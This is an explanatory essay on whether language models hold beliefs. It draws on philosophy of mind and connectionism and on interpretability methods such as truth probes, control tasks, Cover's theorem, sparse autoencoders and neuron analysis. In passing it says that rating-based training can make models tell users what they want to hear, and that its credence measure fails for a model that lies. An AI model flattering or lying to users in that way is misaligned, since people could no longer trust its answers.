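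Interpretationist accounts also start from behaviour, but they define belief by how an observer could interpret that behaviour. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can predict its complex behaviour much more simply by attributing beliefs and desires to it than by studying its physics or design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Heddy, who boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions form a pattern once we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs by this standard. Davidson asked instead whether an observer could make sense of a being's unfamiliar language by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Both thought two conflicting interpretations might sometimes be equally good, with no fact about which is correct.

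Interpretationists care about the stability of a model's outputs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial question is whether those outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. On this view, unstable embeddings would matter only if they made the outputs unstable too.

Lewis's approach leaves more room for embeddings. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. We could use what happens inside Karl's head as well as what he does. If we interpreted a language model this way, its embeddings would be part of the evidence. If we couldn't understand them, we would lose some of that evidence, but we would still have the model's behaviour.

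### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, updates Lewis's project for computers. The task is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Propositional attitudes are attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards something that can be true or false (a proposition). Finding the concepts in a model is not enough to identify these attitudes, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or a mere supposition.

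Chalmers's long-term aim is a system that logs a model's thoughts as it works. In a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No existing method comes close. Ordinary probes need separate training for each proposition, and the people training them must know whether that proposition is true. Chalmers describes a partial advance by Feng and colleagues in 2024, who used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

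Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep, but you actively make that judgement only when the question comes up. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, activations encode the active judgements and weights encode the lasting beliefs. On this view, the sceptics' third premise, that embeddings change with context, applies only to the judgements. People's judgements also come and go as their attention moves, and we don't conclude that they have no lasting beliefs.

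Chalmers thinks that when a model's answer to a question depends on how someone prompts it, the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief on that issue, though it may have beliefs relative to a context. A consistent answer suggests a belief, which is true if the answer is correct and false if it is wrong. On this view, a model can have stable beliefs on some questions and not on others, whereas the sceptics' conclusion covers everything a model might believe.

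### States that do not aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model's states are correct or incorrect only relative to its training data. Their argument relies on a further requirement for belief, that its standard of correctness is truth. Imagination has no such standard, so falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not a mistake. A representation whose only function was to help predict text could in principle meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still fail this one.

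Hofweber and colleagues think this generally rules out belief in models trained only to predict text, but not in chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot further by having people rate its answers and adjusting its weights to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the states behind the answers can come to aim at truth and become beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera might have the same effect. So might training it on text that its developers chose because it was true, although text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

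However, as the paper acknowledges, raters can reward only what they think is true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same kind of training as making models better at "telling users what they want to hear". But children also learn from adults who approve of statements that match the adults' own beliefs, and we still say that children have beliefs. The objection may show that truth is not a model's only aim, without showing that the model has no beliefs.

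The requirement also makes contradictions in a model's answers harder to interpret. Although the world contains no contradictions, a model's training text contains many. A model that contradicts itself may therefore be falling short of a standard of rationality, or it may have learned that text accurately.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure credence from the output alone. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities it gives to every way of agreeing and every way of disagreeing:

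credence in p = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "yes", 0.1 to "sure", 0.2 to "no" and the remaining 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't require decoding an embedding, so it doesn't matter how many dimensions the embedding has or how opaque they are. But the method captures only the beliefs that a model reveals, and it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

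### A person swayed by framing

Suppose Anna asks two surgeons about the same operation. One says that 90 out of 100 patients survive, and she confidently judges it safe and agrees to it. The other says that 10 out of 100 patients die, and she just as confidently judges it unsafe and refuses. Both surgeons gave her the same survival rate, so conditionalising on either statement should lead her to the same credence, unless she takes the choice of words as a hint about what the surgeon thinks.

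Anna's judgement about the operation's safety is incoherent by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, though it guides her actions. She may still be accurate and coherent about almost everything else, including the survival rate. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people's beliefs are imperfectly coherent, but think they are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful.

Anna resembles Geraldine, a character in Schwitzgebel's paper on the dispositional account. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. A credence of 0.6 would misdescribe her, because she is confident in both situations. According to *Why beliefs are not dispositional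 stereotypes* (2023), which opposes the account, Schwitzgebel's main argument for it is that it explains such in-between cases better than rival accounts do.

An interpretationist might find two equally good readings of Anna and conclude that neither is uniquely correct. Chalmers's treatment of prompt-dependent answers would imply that she made two judgements and has no stable belief about whether the operation is safe. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, to which standards of rationality do not apply. If Anna is irrational, it is because she has beliefs that ought to fit together.

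All of these accounts allow Anna to have beliefs, and most locate the problem in one particular belief. We should be equally lenient with a language model, but the amount of variation matters. Schwitzgebel concedes that describing what people believe would have little purpose if cases like Geraldine's were the norm. A model that reversed its answers to most questions whenever someone rephrased them would be a much weaker candidate for belief than Anna.

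## Earlier arguments that distributed networks cannot hold separate beliefs

We can ask which of a person's beliefs led her to refuse an operation, even if her beliefs fit together badly. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that this question makes no sense for some neural networks, because nothing inside them corresponds to one belief rather than another. They concluded that if human memory works like one of these networks, nobody has beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does. Their reasoning matters here because language models also spread information across weights that mean little individually.

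### What everyday psychology assumes

According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate, meaningful and causally active. Beliefs are separate because a person can lose one and keep the rest. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are meaningful because their effects depend on what they are about. People who think that snow in the mountains will delay the train typically expect a delay when they learn that there is snow there.

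Their example of causal activity involves Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We normally assume that only one of these possibilities is what actually happened, so one belief can lead to his conclusion while the other plays no part in it.

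Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks the first of these assumptions needs a qualification because beliefs come and go in small groups. For example, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can reach him by phone. But a group of two or three beliefs is still a small part of what Henry knows.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits stood for an animal and the last eight for an attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for ten true propositions and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales",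 which were not in its training set.

This network, called Network A, has 68 connection weights and five biases, one for each hidden and output unit, for a total of 73 adjustable numbers. Weights on inputs of zero have no effect, so only 41 of these numbers affect the answer to "Dogs have fur". Of those 41, 33 also affect the answer to "Dogs have paws". No group of weights is used only for "Dogs have fur", and altering a weight to change one answer is likely to disturb others.

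Network B was trained the same way, but with one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". If each proposition were stored as a separate sentence, the two networks would differ by one sentence. Instead, the differences were spread over the whole network, and none could be identified as the new proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a network's stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer, the way we can ask whether Clouseau used his belief about the train. They also concluded that the many possible networks that store this information have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe, and called them a "chaotically disjunctive set". Everyday psychology, by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that explains what they do.

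Ramsey and colleagues then compared belief to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. When chemists adopted a better theory, they decided that phlogiston did not exist. But astronomers who rejected Ptolemy's theory still believed in planets and decided only that he had been wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no general rule separates the two kinds of case, and that the choice is a "judgment call". Someone could therefore accept everything they said about Network A and still conclude that beliefs are real but stored in an unexpected way.

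### Causes without separate parts

Some critics, including Dennett, objected to the network itself, doubting that it could be scaled up from fifteen or twenty propositions to thousands. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their thesis was conditional, so it would hold even if such networks turned out to be poor models of memory. Language models have since shown that networks can scale to thousands of propositions.

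Egan objected that the representation of a proposition can have effects even if the network has no separate part for that proposition, because a spread-out state can be a cause too. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia. The gene has a distinct role in genetics, although the chemicals that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief might be a separate item in an explanation of what someone does without being a separate item in a description of weights. Egan added that beliefs presumably do not correspond to separate structures in the brain either, so the argument, if it worked, would threaten human beliefs whether or not the brain resembles Network A.

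In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark makes a related point about the "chaotic" set of networks. A good higher-level explanation may group together mechanisms that differ physically. For example, "corkscrew" is a useful word even though corkscrews can work by levers, screws or compressed air. Dennett's view of belief avoids the problem because it locates beliefs in patterns of behaviour and does not require an inner item for each one.

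These replies show that beliefs could exist in a network without separate parts, but they do not help anyone read a belief from the network, because a probe needs some internal difference to detect. *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) is more helpful here. It describes a concrete network as a counterexample to the claim that when one representation is causally active, every other representation stored in the same units and connections must be active too. Egan reports that one could add or delete a single representation in this network, even though it was stored in a distributed way. A defender of the original argument can answer that whatever is causally separate in such a network is not truly distributed, but this comes close to making the argument true by definition. If "distributed" means that nothing separate exists at any level of description, then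 shared weights are not enough to show that a network is distributed.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain a hidden encoding that keeps beliefs separate. A computer, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory so that nobody could find the sentence by casual inspection, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. They accepted that finding such an encoding in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find it. Truth directions, if they exist, are one candidate for a separate part that nobody could see in the weights.

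### Beliefs as patterns of activity

Several critics proposed looking at the activity of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Other propositions produce different values, so each proposition has its own point in a four-dimensional space, even though they all share the same weights.

Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns of activity don't last the way beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it until now. A pattern of activity exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and a network like theirs can have only one pattern at a time.

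The critics then suggested that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but denied that they are separate in the way beliefs must be. The disposition to produce one pattern depends on the same weights as the disposition to produce another, so we still can't say that Clouseau's belief about the train was active while his belief about the hotel was not.

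Both sides of this exchange assume that the same kind of thing must last for years and also act separately on a particular occasion. Egan sees no reason to assume this. Lasting beliefs could depend on the weights and active judgements on the patterns of activity, as Chalmers also suggests. Older theories in which beliefs are stored as sentences in the head need a similar division, because nobody has room for a separate sentence for each of their beliefs.

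Language models also differ from Network A in a way that helps the critics. They keep an embedding for every token in the context, so if a prompt mentions both the closed hotel and the cancelled train, each fact has its own set of embeddings. An experimenter can stop the model from using the hotel sentence when it judges whether the butler is lying, see how much the answer changes, and then do the same with the train. The result may be unclear if either fact is enough by itself, but it still makes sense to ask which fact the model used. That question is harder to ask about facts that come only from the weights.

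Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, developed the proposal about activity into a theory. In a trained network, the patterns of hidden-unit activity for different inputs often fall into clusters. Shea argued that these clusters have meaning, and that researchers had gone wrong by asking what each hidden unit represents. On this theory, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its inputs share and that distinguishes them from inputs in other clusters. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, the hidden units separated vowels from consonants before the output units picked out individual sounds.

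Clusters can explain why a network gets new cases right, which a list of weights cannot. If a new input falls into the vowel cluster because it is a vowel, the later steps will treat it appropriately, but if a consonant falls there, the network has misrepresented it. This possibility of error matters because a state that could never be wrong would not be a belief about anything.

Shea's theory has two limits that matter for language models. First, it relies on the modeller to decide what the outputs mean. Network A's output meant "true" or "false" because Ramsey and colleagues decided that it did. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so nothing in its design guarantees that its embeddings will cluster by truth. Second, the theory treats each cluster as a simple claim about the current input, without a subject and predicate.

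### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) based another objection to neural networks on the structure of beliefs. The belief that Mary loves John has the same parts as the belief that John loves Mary, in a different arrangement, and anyone who can think one can also think the other. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of reusable symbols, as sentences consist of words. If a network instead had one unit for each thought, it could have the unit for one of these thoughts without the unit for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could account for human thought only by implementing a language-like system of symbols.

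Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, accepts this argument for networks with one unit per thought, but finds a gap in its extension to distributed networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that different thoughts would use different groups of units. When two thoughts are patterns over the same units, a network that can produce one already has the units it needs to produce the other. Whether it can produce both then depends on its training.

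Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, argued that distributed patterns have parts, but the parts change with context. His example in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) uses Pylyshyn's suggestion that a network's representation of coffee can be found by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The result includes features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain", so it represents coffee as it appears in a cup. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee would leave something quite different, perhaps dry granules in a cylinder, and the representation of coffee in a tree would be different again.

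The table gives a simplified, invented version.

| Feature | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 1 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 |
| Touching porcelain | 1 | 0 |
| Dry granules | 0 | 1 |
| Touching metal | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarity of the two columns is 2/4, or 0.5, so the patterns are far from identical. But a later unit that adds up the first two rows gets 2 in both cases, so it can respond to coffee wherever it is. Smolensky claims that such common features function almost as a fixed symbol would. The patterns have a family resemblance, which leads the network to process them in similar ways.

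Lormand objected that the pattern from the cup represents a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell that is touching porcelain, rather than coffee, and that it would mean the same thing in any context. To treat the liquid, the granules and the beans on the tree as the same stuff, the network would need something else to mark them all as coffee, and that could well be a symbol that does not change with context. Context-dependent meanings also make it hard to explain how meanings combine, because the meaning of "Mary loves John" should depend on the meaning of "loves", not the other way around.

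Lormand is right that resemblance needs to be shown, since burnt toast would also activate the units in the first two rows of the table. But his objection does not support scepticism about embeddings. He and Smolensky both think that a network that handles coffee properly must have something in common across contexts. They disagree about whether it is a shared feature of varying patterns or an additional symbol, but either could give a probe something stable to read.

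The small shifts that Scott, Pat and Liesaputra measured when a cat and a mouse swapped roles in a sentence fit Smolensky's view that the parts of a representation vary somewhat with context. The shifts do not show whether the model represents either sentence as true.

### Can two networks share a content?

Comparing Networks A and B raised a further problem. Two people who both believe that dogs have fur have something in common, but the two networks have different weights. Two language models may even have embeddings of different lengths, as the smaller and larger Llama models do.

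The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a representation gets its content from its position in a space of possible patterns of activity, so that similar contents lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions are comparable only within one space. There is no distance between a point in a four-dimensional space and a point in a seven-dimensional one. Even if two spaces had the same number of dimensions, we would have to know that the dimensions stood for the same things before comparing positions, and the theory was supposed to explain that kind of sameness of content.

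As Shea recounts, Churchland later turned to the relations between points, drawing on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. Their method, published in 2000, measures the distance between every pair of points within each network and then calculates how closely the two lists of distances correlate, without comparing a point in one network with a point in the other.

Suppose that one network has two hidden units and another has three:

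| Animal | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Cat | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Fish | (3, 4) | (1, 5, 4) |

In both networks, dog and cat are 3 apart, cat and fish are 4 apart, and dog and fish are 5 apart. The points form the same triangle, although each has different coordinates in the two spaces. If every distance in the second network were twice as long, the correlation between the two sets of distances would still be 1. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours and found that networks with different numbers of hidden units arranged the colours in very similar ways.

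This answers the objection that different dimensions make comparison impossible. It also counts against the claim that networks storing the same information need not have anything in common. Fodor and Lepore replied that the results had no bearing on whether contents are similar. They have a point, because the shape formed by a set of points does not determine what each point stands for. For example, if all of a model's embeddings were reflected in a mirror placed between the true statements and the false ones, the two groups would change places but every distance would stay the same. We therefore cannot identify the true group from distances alone. We also need to know how the points relate to the world or to what the model does. Shea's theory supplies this by tying each cluster to the inputs that produce it and the task it serves.

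### Translating between models

More recent work translates individual points instead of comparing shapes. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "embedding" to mean the single list of numbers a model produces for a whole passage. They trained a program to translate embeddings between two models' spaces through a shared format, without any information about which embeddings came from the same text. Training favoured translations that resembled the second model's real embeddings, preserved the distances between passages, and returned to the original embeddings when translated back.

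For the best pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings. In some tests, the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake. This would hardly be possible if each model arranged meanings in its own arbitrary way. Dar (2025) then achieved a similar alignment in *mini-vec2vec* with a linear transformation, which is much simpler.

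But a good translation of a passage's meaning may lose the difference between a true sentence and a false one. "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together. A cosine similarity of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, which is easily large enough to confuse the two sentences. Even a perfect translation would preserve a widespread error as accurately as a fact.

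Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted simple maps between the token embeddings of language models of different sizes, and used these maps to transfer probes and steering vectors from one model to another. The same method could test whether two models represent truth in the same way. One would train a truth probe on the first model, transfer it to the second using a map fitted without truth labels, and check whether it ranks new statements correctly there.

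## Whether many dimensions prevent stable encoding

A truth probe reads a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The extra dimensions protect that direction from unrelated changes, but they also make it harder to find the right one, because with so many directions to choose from, a researcher can easily find one that fits the data by accident.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

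Suppose we fix one vector of length 1 in d dimensions and pick another at random, with every direction equally likely. We can rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine similarity is therefore 1/√d.

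The root-mean-square cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d. In two dimensions this is 0.71, so two random directions usually overlap a lot. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B it is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much an unrelated change disturbs a readout. If an extra sentence in the prompt moves an embedding by 14 units in a random direction, its value along any fixed direction typically changes by 14/64, or about 0.2. In two dimensions the typical change would be about 10. But a model's additions to an embedding are not random, and some contexts may move it directly along the truth direction. We would need experiments to find out how often that happens.

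A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other. It has room for many more if we allow every cosine to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, for some small number ε. The chance that two random directions fall outside this range is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside the range is less than:

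N² exp(−dε²/2)

The expected number of bad pairs is below 1 when N is less than exp(dε²/4), so at least one set of N directions must have none. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives exp(10.24), or about 28,000 directions. For ε = 0.2, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. With only 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, it guarantees only one direction.

### Superposition

A model could use this room to store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each feature, such as "about Paris" or "part of a question", would have its own direction. The embedding would be the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

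To read one feature, a later layer or a probe takes the dot product of the embedding with that feature's direction. The result is the feature's own strength plus a little interference from every other active feature. If 40 others are active at strength 1, in random directions, the interference is typically √40/64, or about 0.1. If 28,000 are active, it is about 2.6, which is too much to read a feature of strength 1 reliably. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Language probably meets this condition, since any one sentence is unrelated to most subjects.

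If embeddings work this way, each of the 4,096 numbers mixes thousands of features, and we should expect it to mean nothing by itself. Some directions can still have a clear meaning, even though the sceptics are right that the numbers have no labels.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cautions against assuming that features are directions. The paper describes one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. Hewitt produced these vectors by optimisation, so they may not resemble anything the model uses by itself, though Hewitt doubts that anyone has a good definition of a "natural" vector. Hewitt also accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may behave as the hypothesis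 predicts. The experiments still give reason not to assume that twice the value along a truth direction means twice the confidence, or that the direction means the same thing at values far outside the tested range.

### A changing embedding with a fixed readout

Let t, u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where t is a truth direction. The table compares three invented embeddings, using a probe that measures the value along t and has b = 0.

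| Embedding | Value along t | Readout | Cosine with the first embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3t + 10u₁ | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3t + 10u₂ | 3 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| −3t + 10u₁ | −3 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The first two embeddings are almost perpendicular (their cosine is 9/109), but they have the same readout. The first and third are much more alike but have opposite readouts. Overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a belief-like state has changed.

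This affects how we should read Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that, in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a fixed embedding accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a word's embeddings. These models are tiny by current standards. Ethayarajh collected a word's embeddings from many contexts, found the direction that accounted for the most of their total squared length, and calculated its share. To correct for the narrow cone in which all the embeddings lay, Ethayarajh then subtracted the share that a single direction could explain for randomly chosen words.

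Suppose that a word's embedding always consists of 2 units along a fixed direction t plus 10 units in a perpendicular direction that is new for each context. Over many contexts, the best single direction explains about 4/104, or 4%, of the embeddings' total squared length, even though the value along t is always exactly 2. So we might see a share below 5% whether nothing about the word is stable or one property is perfectly stable.

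Other research from the same year shows that some properties were easy to read from embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe to identify each word's part of speech from ELMo's first-layer embeddings, and it was right for 97.2% of words. A fixed probe could thus identify parts of speech even in ELMo, one of the three models in which no fixed vector could replace a word's embeddings.

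### Drifting codes in animals

Something similar happens in brains. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported that as mice repeatedly ran a familiar virtual-reality maze over several weeks, many neurons in their parietal cortex changed which parts of the task they responded to. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The mice kept performing the task well, so they presumably still knew which way to turn.

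Drift does make neural activity harder to decode. In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on one day's recordings from the olfactory cortex of mice was close to chance at identifying odours 32 days later. A state can therefore keep its function even when a fixed decoder can no longer identify it.

Language models are easier to study in this respect. Their weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a probe does not go out of date until the developers train the model further. Only the context changes between uses, and an experimenter can control it completely.

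### Fitting random labels

The main risk with many dimensions is that a probe can fit its training data even when the embeddings don't encode the property it is meant to detect. A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can generally fit any two-way labeling of up to 4,097 points. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated what fraction of labelings such a boundary can fit when there are more points.

Let C(p, N) be the number of ways of labelling p points in N dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains the proof by adding one more point. Each separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a particular point uses up one dimension,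 so C(p, N − 1) labellings allow both. This gives:

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Solving this and dividing by 2^p, the total number of labellings, gives the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate. This share equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose a researcher has 6,084 statements, with 4,096-dimensional embeddings in general position, and labels each statement "true" or "false" by tossing a coin. A linear probe could almost certainly still get all 6,084 right. The probability that it couldn't equals the probability of getting 4,096 or more heads in 6,083 tosses. The average is about 3,042 heads, with a standard deviation of 39, so 4,096 is 27 standard deviations above the average. With 8,192 statements, half of all labellings would be separable, and with 10,000, almost none would be.

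The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any 4,096 or fewer of them are linearly independent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails for data with a simpler underlying structure, and that the number of dimensions the data span then matters more than the full number. If the embeddings of our 6,084 statements all lay in the same 200 dimensions, and were in general position there, half of all labellings of 400 statements would be separable, but almost no labellings of the full 6,084 would be, so a perfect fit would be impressive. But small irregularities can spread real embeddings slightly into many more dimensions, and a probe can use those too. Cover's count is therefore best treated as a worst case that a researcher has to rule out.

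### Held-out statements and control tasks

Researchers usually test the probe on held-out statements to rule out memorisation. A probe that has only memorised random labels will get about half of these statements right, however many dimensions the embeddings have. With 1,000 held-out statements, the standard deviation due to luck is 1.6 percentage points, so even an accuracy of 60% would be very hard to explain by chance.

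However, a probe can score well on new statements without having learned anything general. In Hewitt and Liang's data, most of the words in the test sentences had also appeared in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by memorizing word by word that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in their data, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

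| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units learns nonsense labels nearly as well, so its high score is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

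The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard baseline. According to the survey, if a probe has low selectivity, we cannot tell whether it has exploited spurious features.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection based on its own probing method, which reached 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested that the method had little ability to learn a task by itself. The paper considers the possibility that the embeddings already contain what the control task requires. The task's random tags follow no rule, but a model's embeddings carry information about which word they belong to, and a probe needs little more than that to look up the word's tag.

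If this is right, the 71.2% in the table is partly evidence of stability. The linear probe learned an arbitrary tag for each word in one set of sentences and applied it correctly in others far more often than guessing among 45 tags would allow. A word's embeddings must therefore have shared something the probe could detect across contexts, at least in ELMo's first layer.

Truth probes need similar checks. For example, a researcher could give each city a random label and test how well a probe applies those labels to new statements about the same cities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether an embedding from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. Embeddings from early in the reasoning succeed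 more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among embeddings from the same position and trained control probes on them. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have chosen in advance. They can also try to break an embedding into parts without deciding beforehand what those parts should be.

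Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons, the hidden units of the small network in each layer, as units of analysis because many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition caused this mixing, undoing it would be the remedy.

A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a separate network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

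h ≈ b + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ

The dictionary usually has many more directions (the a's) than the embedding has dimensions. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing h accurately and penalises it for large strengths (the f's), so most strengths are zero for any given embedding. Researchers then look at the texts in which a direction is active and try to name it. After a first study on a one-layer model, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

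An autoencoder reproduces embeddings imperfectly, and what it leaves out can matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's embeddings at one layer with an autoencoder's version usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. With the invented embedding 3t + 10u₁, an autoencoder that reproduced only 10u₁ would capture 92% of the squared length but lose the truth value completely. Sparse autoencoders can also score well on common measures when trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so their output needs controls as much as a probe's does.

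### Reading single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked separately at the positive and negative activations of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, leaving only 2 to 4% that researchers do not yet understand. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

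Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to how neurons grow during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings.

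In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its small networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. With these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which a given neuron fires.

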